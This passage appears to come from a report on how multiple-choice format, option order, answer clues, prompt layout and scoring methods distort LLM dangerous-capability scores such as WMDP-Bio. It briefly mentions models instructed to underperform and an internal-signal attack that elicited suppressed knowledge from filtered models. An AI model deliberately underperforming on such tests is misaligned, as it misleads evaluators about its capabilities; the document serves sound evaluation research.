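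Very different models can therefore get the same bias score. Suppose one model flips on 40% of questions and picks A for 35% of its answers to them, while another flips on only 8% but picks A for 75% of its answers to those. Both split their other answers to these questions evenly among B, C and D, and spread their answers to the remaining questions evenly across all four options. Each model then chooses A for 29% of all answers and gets the same score, although the order of the options affects five times as many questions in the first model.

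Ok and colleagues measured flip rate and skew in 41 open models on up to 12 tests. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33) and depended more on the model's letter preference, as estimated by PriDe. Most flips occurred on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had suspected.

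The link between flip rate and accuracy is partly arithmetic. If a model's answer to a question flips, at least one of its answers over the rotations must be wrong, because two different options cannot both be right. With m options and average accuracy a, the flip rate therefore cannot exceed m(1 − a). A model that scores 99% on a four-option test can flip on at most 4% of questions, while one that scores 75% could flip on all of them. Order effects are therefore hard to detect on a test that a model has nearly mastered. Arithmetic does not explain the whole link, because the correlation was also strong among models with accuracies of 75% or less on four-option tests, where this limit does not restrict the flip rate.

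On tests with at least four options, moving the correct option from the worst letter to the best raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points. The PriDe correction cut this gap to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged. It makes the model's uncertain answers less concentrated on one letter, but those answers still change with the order of the options.

Another method is to ask each question in one order and in the reverse order, multiply each option's two probabilities, and pick the option with the largest product. An option at A moves to D in the reverse order, so a steady preference for early letters cancels out. This reduced the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. The share of model pairs that swapped ranks when the order changed also fell, from 15.4% to 10.6%, whereas PriDe did not change that share. Applying PriDe and then the reversal method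 cut the gap to 5.3 points.

Making answers more stable does not always make them correct. About two in five of the flips that the reversal method removed ended in a consistently wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions on which models chose the same wrong option in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. A tester who looked only at stability would count those wrong answers as an improvement.

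### Order effects in stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, while developers make inability claims about much stronger ones. Ok and colleagues also tested three closed GPT models on 535 MMLU questions, asking for a one-letter reply. They asked the questions twice in one of the four rotations to compare the effect of a new order with the effect of asking again.

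| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answers that changed when asked again | Answers that changed in a new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated in the same order. None of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for any letter. The flip rate limits how much the score can change, because a question whose answer never changes adds the same amount to the score in every rotation. For gpt-6.1-sol, the scores in any two of the four rotations can differ by at most 3.6 points.

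Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, which has five options per question. On 1,037 older questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% in the original order and 98.7% after the options were shuffled. The scores of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking also changed by 0.3 points or less. Ku concludes that position bias is absent, but the design could have missed some, because it used only one shuffle and models that score above 97% make few errors that a new order could reveal as position bias.

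When the options were reordered, the less accurate models' individual answers changed more than their total scores. QwQ-32B scored 93.2% both times, although 32 answers changed from right to wrong and another 32 from wrong to right. Two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 57% and 63%. Between 25% and 30% of their answers switched between right and wrong, in either direction, yet their totals moved by less than a percentage point. These small models also gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions when Ku asked for five replies with the options in the same order, so ordinary variation probably explains much of the change.

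Such changes cancel out much less reliably on a short test. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, one of the two small models scored 53% in the original order and 65% after the shuffle, but its score moved by 0.1 points on the 1,037 older questions. A tester who had seen only the short test might have concluded that the order of the options changes the model's score by 12 points.

### NonsenseQA and the worked examples in a prompt

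Order can have a much larger effect when the prompt contains worked examples, which are questions shown with their answers before the real question. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA to isolate this effect. Its 1,000 questions and their four options are all strings of random words, and the researchers picked the "correct" option at random. The words contain no information about the answer, so a model should score 25%.

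Researchers gave 13 open models five worked examples before each question and moved the correct option to the same position in the examples and the question, so if the answer to every example was C, the answer to the question was also C. Two models, Nemotron-Cascade-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, averaged above 95% accuracy, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS-20B referred directly to the examples' answers in its written reasoning, while Qwen3-8B did well without mentioning them.

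The study reports inconsistent scores for its control condition. According to its text, all models scored near 25% when the correct options were in random positions, but its detailed results list scores from 34% to 99% for the original order. The experiment shows that models can answer from position patterns, but the size of the increase over the control is uncertain.

The same manipulation raised scores on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 43% with the options in their original order and up to 71% when the correct answer was in the same position in the examples and the question. Using such a prompt in a dangerous-capability test would make the model look far more knowledgeable than it is. Developers can avoid this by varying the correct letter in the examples or leaving the examples out.

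Moving the correct options could also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options, Phi-4 scored 58% with the options in their original order but 36% with the correct option in the position where it scored lowest. Nowak and colleagues attribute such drops to models relying on the position of options. The models may also have seen the questions in their original order during training, and the unusual examples may have confused them.

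The results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, are easier to interpret because the researchers kept the examples fixed and changed only the position of the correct option in the question. Each model's score still varied by 3 to 12 points across positions. Average scores were between 25% and 51%, so the models were unsure of many answers, and those answers could change. Some of the variation may be noise, since many models generate text with some randomness and could score differently on a second run with the same order.

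Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the letters with identical dashes and asking the model to write out the full text of its chosen option. A small program then finds the option closest in meaning to the reply. According to the plain-language summary of *ABCD* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, most models that had scored 95% on nonsense then fell to roughly 25%. But in the detailed results, the two models that had averaged above 95% fell only to 49% and 54%. Writing out the answer reduced the bias more than removing the letters did, and doing both reduced it most.

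On real tests, the new format cut the variance between orders to about a third on average. It also lowered some models' scores. GPT-OSS-20B's average fell from 55% to 43% on MMLU-Pro and from 83% to 72% on CommonsenseQA. Some of the lost points may have come from following position patterns, and others may have been lost because the model had to copy an option exactly. Hanna and Feng note that Zheng and colleagues had also found that removing the letters reduced bias but usually lowered accuracy. A low score in the dash format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, unless the model also scores low with ordinary letters.

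### How many orders a test needs

Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, but most researchers use only the four rotations. Ok and colleagues ran eight open models on four tests, using all 24 orders. Answers changed on 37.7% of questions across the rotations and on 47.2% across all 24 orders. For six of the models, the researchers also counted the questions that the model got right in some orders and wrong in others, and 77% of those could be identified from the rotations alone.

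Rotating the options changes where the list starts but not the sequence in which they follow one another. In the radiator question, for example, heat comes just before light in every rotation except the one that starts with light. Rotations will therefore seldom reveal that a model's answer depends on which option comes immediately before the correct one. About one in ten questions that looked stable across the rotations flipped in another balanced set of four orders.

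Four rotations are enough to compare models, since they produced almost the same ranking as the full set of 24 orders. They also place each correct option at each letter once, which makes the average score fair to models that favor a particular letter. Showing that an individual answer is stable would require testing all 24 orders, and a ten-option question has more than 3.6 million.

Testers should also repeat one order, because otherwise they cannot tell an order effect from the ordinary variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. For the 3,668 questions in the Inspect Evals version of WMDP, four rotations and one repeat require 18,340 replies, compared with 88,032 for all 24 orders.

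### What order could do to a hazardous-knowledge score

None of these four studies used WMDP, LAB-Bench or the Virology Capabilities Test. The closest material is the college chemistry and computer security questions among the MMLU questions that Ok and colleagues used. Any figure for the effect on a dangerous-capability test is therefore extrapolated from ordinary exams.

If reordering the options switches a share f of n answers between right and wrong, with both directions equally likely, the two scores will typically differ by about √(f/n). The three closed GPT models changed between 2% and 21% of their answers when the options were reordered. With f at 5%, the typical difference is 0.6 points on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP and 2.2 points on the 108 questions of ProtocolQA. With f at 20%, the differences are 1.3 and 4.3 points. Some of this difference would appear even if the tester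 ran the test twice in the same order.

Option order alone will therefore probably move the score of a frontier model with no strong letter preference by about a point on a large test and by a few points on a short one. By comparison, clues in the options added 15 points in the earlier worked example. Order could decide whether a frontier model crosses a threshold only if its score was already close to that threshold. Small open models' scores can move by 10 points or more if the correct options cluster at one letter, and the same may be true of a stronger model that is guessing on most of a very hard test.

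These estimates apply to models that try to answer correctly, since a model told to do badly may choose letters differently. They also don't cover multiple-response questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test, where a model doesn't choose a single letter but might be more likely to accept early statements than late ones.

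## Experiments that hide the question or the answer options

Shuffling the options leaves any clues in their wording intact. Researchers measure those clues with choices-only tests, which hide the question. For the question about the flat loaf, a choices-only test would show just the four answers: the kitchen was too warm, the water killed the yeast, the dough needed more salt, the dough stood for too long. Most people would guess that someone's bread had failed and pick the dead yeast. If a model scores well above the 25% chance level, it can find many of the answers without seeing the question.

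Balepur and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models beat chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options. In 2025, another team tried this method on a test of hazardous knowledge.

### WMDP-Bio without its questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing texts about hazardous biology from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of the subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. If the models could work out answers from the options, the researchers might mistake good guesses for knowledge that had slipped through the filter. This was a real risk because always choosing the longest option scores 46% without using a model.

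The team then showed three larger open models only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. If everything above chance came from clues, the clues revealed between 33% and 40% of the answers. The earlier worked example, in which clues added 15 points to a score, assumed that they revealed a third.

All three models chose the correct option on the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. If they had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a separate test, WMDP-Bio Robust. Their figures imply that the three models scored 34%, 29% and 27% on those 868 questions when shown only the options. These scores are close to chance, but part of the drop from the full test is automatic because the selection removed only questions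 that the models had got right. Llama 3.3's 34% suggests that some clues remain.

The next table shows how smaller models scored when they saw the questions as usual. The strong filter removed every training document that contained several terms from a specialist list. The weak filter let some of those documents back into the last phase of training if a second program judged them harmless. The last column gives scores on a version of the test without visible answer options, explained below.

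| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Completion version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | about chance |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | about chance |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
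| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Leaving out the shortcut questions lowers the scores of the unfiltered model and the four models from other developers by 8 to 10 points. After the standard correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scores 37% on the full test and 24% on the robust questions. On the full test, the unfiltered model beats the longest-option rule by only 7 points, and both filtered models score below that rule.

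Clues raise scores, so a model that scores low despite them probably knows even less than its score suggests. This means the error is on the cautious side when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Clues are a bigger problem when a developer treats a middling score as a sign of danger, or uses the test to check whether a safeguard has removed knowledge.

### Clues, knowledge or memory

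A model may also choose the right option without the question because it knows the subject. In the bread example, the length and style of "the water killed the yeast" don't show that it is correct. To pick it, a model has to infer the question and know that dead yeast stops dough from rising. In one of the shortcut questions that O'Brien and colleagues print, a model could rely on either the length and detail of the options or its knowledge of the subject. Each option describes a job that some viral molecule might do. The correct one is the longest and most detailed, but a model that knows virology could also guess which molecule the question was about.

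The filtered models were trained on far less of the relevant biology, yet they still got 49% and 57% of the shortcut questions right, compared with 34% to 35% of the robust ones. This suggests that a good part of the success on shortcut questions doesn't depend on specialist knowledge. But filtering lowered scores more on the shortcut questions (17 to 24 points) than on the robust ones (about 9 points). If the models had relied only on surface clues such as length, removing virology papers from the training data should have had little effect on their shortcut scores.

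So the 405 questions probably include some with clumsy options and others that are easy for a model that knows a little biology. Removing the second kind makes the test harder but not fairer, so the robust score may understate what a model knows, just as the full score overstates it. Showing only the options to a filtered and an unfiltered model could separate the two kinds. Both models should do about equally well on questions with surface clues, but the unfiltered model should do better on questions that require knowledge.

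Memorisation is another possible explanation, because WMDP is public and a model may have seen its questions and answers during training. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 for this reason. Its developer says its training data ends in December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024. Llama 3.3 had the highest choices-only score of the three models, and a question counted as a shortcut only if Llama 3.3 also got it right. If the reported date is correct, memorised WMDP questions are therefore an unlikely explanation for any of the 405 shortcuts. The objection about knowledge remains, since Llama 3.3 could have been trained on the scientific papers behind the questions.

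A failed experiment shows how easily a multiple-choice score can rise without a gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to fill them with errors, then added the results to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant. Training on these texts often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests instead. In theory, false biology can't teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the tests.

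They also checked whether too little practice with multiple choice caused the filtered models' low scores. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from MMLU's training material, after removing any that contained terms from the filter's list. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Lack of practice explains little of the filtered model's low score.

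When the team needed 1,000 more questions for another experiment, they tried to keep the clues out from the start. They told the question-writing model which letter the correct answer should have and asked it not to make that answer the longest.

### The completion version

The completion version of WMDP-Bio scores each of the four answers separately by its probability, corrected for length. The options never appear together, so the model can't compare them or rule any out.

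Of the 1,273 questions, 197 can't be answered without seeing the options. Some have options that refer to other options, such as "all of the above" or "both A and C". Others ask for the best or worst item on the list. A baking question of this kind would be "Which of these mistakes would do the most harm to a dough?" O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find these questions and kept the other 1,076.

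Hiding the options lowered scores much more than removing the shortcut questions did. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full test, 64.6% on the robust questions, and 46.3% with the options hidden. Lucky guesses can't explain the difference, because the chance level is 25% in both formats. The last two scores come from smaller tests with different sets of questions, so they are not exactly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

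Some of the fall comes from losing the clues and the chance to eliminate wrong options, but some may come from the completion method itself. A model that has learned that hot water kills yeast might give a high probability to "the water was too hot" but a low one to "thermal death of the leavening organism", which means the same. The method can therefore score a question as wrong when the model would have answered it correctly in its own words.

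The format also affects how well a safeguard seems to work. The strong filter removes about half of the unfiltered model's score above chance on both the full test and the robust questions, but nearly all of it on the completion version. A developer testing the same filter on the same subject matter could conclude that half the knowledge remains or that almost none does, depending on which version they used.

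Even the ranking of safeguards depends on the format. The researchers compared their filter with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did on the multiple-choice questions, but slightly less on the completion version.

An attack on the filtered models produced a similar split. The researchers searched for small changes to a model's internal signals that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes during the test. This raised scores surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but not on the completion version. The researchers guess that the attack taught the model general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, a tester who saw only the multiple-choice result would have reported hidden knowledge that the model didn't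 have.

### Free answers and answer matching

Testers can also drop the answer options and let the model write its own answer. Chandak and colleagues argue for this approach in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). In answer matching, a judge model only checks whether a reply means the same as a reference answer, so it doesn't need knowledge of the subject. Gringras (2026) reports in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that Chandak and colleagues also found that many questions in well-known tests can be answered from the options alone.

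Matching works best when a question has one correct answer. "What could stop a dough from rising?" works as a multiple-choice question if only one option is correct. Without the options, "the yeast was too old" is a good reply, but it doesn't match a reference answer about hot water. Testers have to rewrite such questions or list several acceptable answers. Otherwise, the new format will make models look less knowledgeable than they are.

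Gringras also cites Myrzakhan and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell by about 25 points on average when they replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones. Gringras cites another team that replaced the correct option with "none of the above" and saw accuracy fall by as much as 70.9%. That team concluded that models often choose the least wrong option rather than recognising the right one. A model that works by elimination needs a list that contains the right answer, and real users seldom have such a list.

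### Five tests in two formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, which Gringras revised in October 2026, directly compares questions with and without answer options. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2) answered 220 questions in both formats. They answered each version twice, once directly and once through a program that asked the model the full question three times and then had it combine the replies. The questions came from five tests. Three concern safe behaviour: sycophancy (whether a model agrees with the user's opinion to please them), bias, and truthfulness about common misconceptions. The other two measure knowledge. None of the five covers biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

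| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias (BBQ) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The percentages are shares of safe or correct answers, with both set-ups counted together. Without options, the models scored lower on MMLU and higher on all three safety tests. The size of the change varied widely between models. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0% when the options were removed, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so Opus replaced GPT-5.2 as the highest scorer of the five models.

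The scoring changed along with the options. A program compared the multiple-choice letters with an answer key, while a judge model graded the open answers, using different instructions for each test. If the judge was lenient about sycophancy, some of the 19.6 points came from that leniency. The differences therefore reflect the whole procedure, including the prompt wording and the scoring, and not just the options.

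Gringras included the questions about AI partly to check whether the judge was lenient, which should have raised open-ended scores there too. Those scores barely changed, but with only ten questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points. The judge also used separate instructions for this test, so it could have been strict here and lenient elsewhere. A check of 30 open-ended answers on the bias test found no lenient marks, but an AI model did the checking. Gringras says blind regrading by people would be the stronger test.

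The MMLU result is the closest to a dangerous-capability test, and guessing and faulty questions can explain much of the gap. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice score from 85.4% to about 80.5%, so lucky guesses account for about half of the 9.2-point gap if the models guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer. Faulty questions account for some of the rest. Three of the 50 questions had wording that made sense only with the options, and when Gringras left them out of one part of the experiment, the gap there fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The judge also marked some open answers as wrong when the model had asked for missing information. Little of the gap is then left for clues or recognition to explain, although 50 questions are too few to be sure. The share due to guessing would be larger for weaker models or harder questions, since a model guesses more often when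 it knows less.

### Why the bias figure changed

An earlier LessWrong post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a gap of 16.2 points between the open-ended and multiple-choice scores on the bias test, instead of 4.8. The open-ended score was 99.2% in both versions, but the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% in the post to 94.3% in the later version. That is a net change of about 68 of the 600 multiple-choice replies from unsafe to safe.

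The revised paper does not explain the change. The multiple-choice scores on the other four tests stayed the same, so the cause is probably specific to the bias test, such as its answer key or a faulty batch of replies, rather than a general change in how the program read letters. The earlier post had defended the finding against the objection that the judge was too lenient with open answers, but the figure that later changed was the multiple-choice score, which is computed automatically and looks more reliable. The 11-point correction is more than twice the remaining difference.

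Gringras found larger scoring problems in another part of the study, which tested whether models refuse the right requests. An earlier version scored replies with a program that looked for typical words of refusal, and the revision used a judge model. The two methods agreed only weakly on 11,622 replies (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Two judge models gave the same verdict 95% of the time.

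The keyword program would have changed four of the five results that Gringras compared. It would have reversed two of them. For example, a 14-point drop for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a rise of about 4 points. In the third, the share of intermediate replies that leaked harmful information fell from 39% to 4%. The fourth changed in its details, and the fifth, a fall in unnecessary refusals, was about the same with both methods. Long replies caused much of the discrepancy, because the program could mistake a wordy explanation for partial compliance.

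### Options that disappear inside a system

Gringras began comparing formats after an unexpected result in a test of scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. One scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered the average score on the truthfulness test from 83.5% to 64.2%. In map-reduce, a first call to the model splits the task into smaller questions, further calls answer these separately, and a final call combines the answers.

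The separate calls almost never received the answer options. Gringras searched 423 of their prompts and found traces of options in eight. The final call still received the original question with its full list of options. To measure the effect of the missing options, Gringras repeated 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions with the options included in every call.

| Model | Direct question | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
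|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

The numbers are safe or correct answers out of 200. Four models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 regained nothing. This is better evidence about the effect of the options than the comparison of formats, because the same program scored all three versions. However, the new prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped by itself.

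In Gringras's smaller trial with commercial agent software, the program that loaded the bias test accidentally left the answer options out of the prompt. The models therefore couldn't choose "unknown", the correct answer when a passage leaves out who did something. None of the four models ever chose it, which looked like a large increase in bias until Gringras read the prompts. A scoring program in the same trial sometimes counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, and fixing this error shrank the gap between two software packages from 48 points to 15.

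The same could happen in a dangerous-capability test if a tester runs multiple-choice questions through an agent system. The score would fall, and the tester might take that as evidence that the model can't do the work, even though most calls to the model didn't include the full question.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

Removing the options can lower a model's score even when clues and scoring play no part, because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, for people as well as models. Someone who can't remember the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list. A test that gives no credit for that knowledge misses a real ability.

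Whether a user needs a model to produce an answer or only to recognise one depends on what information the user already has. A beginner planning an attack might need the model to produce a missing step, while someone with several conflicting sources might need it only to recognise the reliable one. A model that does well with answer options and badly without them could still help the second person.

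Being able to recognise correct answers can also make up for being weak at producing them. A user can ask a model for twenty possible solutions, or collect them from several models, and then have the model that judges answers best choose one. This works only if one of the twenty is right and the judging model can tell it from the others. That is harder than answering a four-option question, because the list may not contain a correct answer. Ordinary multiple choice therefore overstates even the ability to recognise answers. A closer test would include some lists with no correct answer and check whether the model rejects every option.

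## Experiments on prompt wording, answer extraction and refusals

Testers also decide how to lay out a prompt, how to ask for the answer and which replies to accept. Early experiments suggested that these choices could change a model's score by tens of points, even though they don't affect its knowledge.

### Layout and the 76-point spread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts and kept the words the same. They wrote a small grammar that treats a prompt as a list of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can swap separators, join lines, change capitals, and number the options with letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew ten layouts at random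 and measured the spread between the best and worst scores.

The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, and the median was 7.5. GPT-3.5, the only closed model, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56 over 320 layouts. The spread depends on how many layouts a researcher tries, because each new one can widen it but not narrow it.

In one task, a model had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. The 4% score is far below chance, although nobody had asked the model to underperform. The model may have kept repeating one label that was rarely correct.

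The scoring method also affected how sensitive accuracy was to layout. A single small change of layout moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when the researchers compared the probabilities of the valid answers, and in 24% of cases when they required the reply to begin with the expected answer. Under the second method, "The answer is B" counted as wrong even when B was correct.

### Probability scoring compared with a judge

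Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods cause much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. They gave seven models six tests, with twelve prompt templates per test. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the requested form of reply. For the four open models, they scored the multiple-choice tests both by comparing the options' probabilities and by having a judge model read the written replies.

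On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also report a 17-point range for the judged scores, but this must be a mistake, because twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can differ by at most about 2 points.

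Gemma could answer nine questions in ten with every template, but probability scoring put it at chance level with at least one of them. A developer who had used only that template with that scoring method might have made a badly wrong inability claim. One likely cause of the low score is that some templates ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". If the scoring program compares the letters' probabilities at the start of the reply, where the model is about to write "I", the result is a poor guide to which option the model would choose.

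The next table shows how consistent the ranking of the four open models was across templates (1 means the ranking was the same for every template). For the last column, people marked Gemma's replies to 50 questions per test.

| Test | Rank correlation, probability scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
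| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

These results show that changing the template does not make a model lose most of its knowledge. They also cast doubt on the largest early figures, because using the judge reduced the standard deviation of scores for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14 points to 2. But Sclar and colleagues mostly tested models without chat training and put worked examples in the prompt, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

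The judge marked written replies, whereas probability scoring doesn't let the model write any, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model write rather than from the judge. A judge also isn't always necessary, since on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, a program that recognises equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, changing the template changed Gemma's mark on almost half of the individual questions. Tests of hazardous knowledge are closer in difficulty to GPQA than to grade-school science, so the GPQA row is probably the better guide for them.

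### Rewording the question

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded the multiple-choice questions, which Hua and colleagues had left unchanged. They made about 20 new versions of each question on average, and also used a judge. GPT-OSS-20B scored 81.2% on the original MMLU questions. It answered at least one version correctly for 97.0% of the questions, but every version correctly for only 23.4%.

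The last figure depends on a strict rule that makes almost any model look bad. If its errors were independent, a model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 21 versions right on only 34% of questions. Some of the rewordings were also drastic, such as recasting a problem for an artist's studio or as code. The researchers relied on AI models to check that the correct answer stayed the same. When they replaced the models that checked the rewordings and judged the replies, the average share of questions that went from right to wrong on at least one rewording fell from 46% to 36%.

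Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (the latter with minimal reasoning). For each kind of change, they took the variant that lowered the score most and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice tests. Typos, odd spacing and similar damage to words lowered Claude's score by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. When Claude reasoned before answering, its average loss across three kinds of word damage fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

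The paraphrasing figures matter more for a dangerous-capability test than the typo figures, because a tester can avoid typos by proofreading the questions. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the paraphrasing figures may include some ordinary variation between runs.

Even less is known about how format affects tests of whether models behave safely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats these tests' sensitivity to format as a concern that still needs testing, since most of the evidence comes from capability tests. A small trial in July 2026 reworded prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy for 14 models. Most results were too noisy to interpret. The clearest pattern was that models, mainly the weaker ones, became more sycophantic when a request was presented as hypothetical. The trial used only seven base prompts, and because it measured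 behaviour, it can't show how much wording changes a capability score.

### Two questions at once

In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) gave eight models pairs of biology questions from WMDP. Each prompt contained two questions and asked for a two-digit number, with one digit for each answer and no explanation. Accuracy per question fell by between 1% (Mistral Large) and 32% (GPT-4o mini) of its original value, so a drop from 80% to 60% would count as 25%.

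The researchers then merged the two lists of four options into one list of sixteen combinations. Mistral Large, which had lost little with the first layout, lost 11% with this one, and GPT-4o mini lost 36%.

Unfamiliarity with the format explains part of the loss. Fine-tuning on pairs of WMDP chemistry questions reduced the loss on biology pairs by about a quarter for GPT-4o mini (from 31.6% to 23.7%) and by more than a third for GPT-4o (from 8.5% to 5.3%). Putting four worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference for any model. The ban on explanations may account for some of the remaining loss, since it kept the models from working through each question. Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models to do better but did not test any.

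They also added city names to single questions as absurd wrong answers. Going from four options to ten lowered scores by 9% to 13% of their original value. Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of this drop. A model that scores 85% with four options knows about 80% of the answers if it guesses blindly on the rest. With ten options, it would still score 82% even if it guessed among all of them, cities included, which is a relative fall of 3.5%. In both experiments, the models looked less knowledgeable than they had on the ordinary test.

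### Correct answers that the scorer misses

The copied dollar sign described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* could also make the program reject correct answers on WMDP, because the Inspect Evals prompt has a dollar sign in the same place. Testers who use that prompt should read the rejected replies.

Probability scoring can miss a correct answer because of its wording, as in the completion version of WMDP-Bio. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes writing several paraphrases of every option and using the most probable version of each. Testers have to paraphrase the wrong options too. Paraphrasing only the correct ones raised scores by 5 to 9 points, because it gave the right answers more chances to receive a high probability.

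Length limits cause another kind of error. A reasoning model may run out of tokens before it answers, especially on questions that need a lot of thought. If a limit cuts off 5% of replies, and 80% of those would have been right, the score falls by 4 percentage points. Reflection allowed up to 65,536 tokens per reply on its biology tests and gave no credit for replies that ended without an answer.

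On agent tasks, however, Reflection excluded timed-out attempts from the score. In a DNA design task, Beam succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts, failed in four, refused once and ran out of time twice. The published score is 82% (23 of 28). It would be 77% if the timeouts counted as failures, and 85% if both the timeouts and the refusal were excluded.

A judge model can miss correct answers or accept wrong ones. Let c be the share of replies that are really correct, g the share of correct replies that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong replies that it accepts:

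measured score = c × (1 − g) + (1 − c) × f

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong replies and makes no other mistakes, it raises a true score of 20% to 28%, but a true score of 90% only to 91%. Leniency therefore inflates low scores most, and can make a weak model look more dangerous than it is. An overly strict judge lowers high scores most. For example, a judge that rejects 10% of correct replies lowers a score of 90% to 81%.

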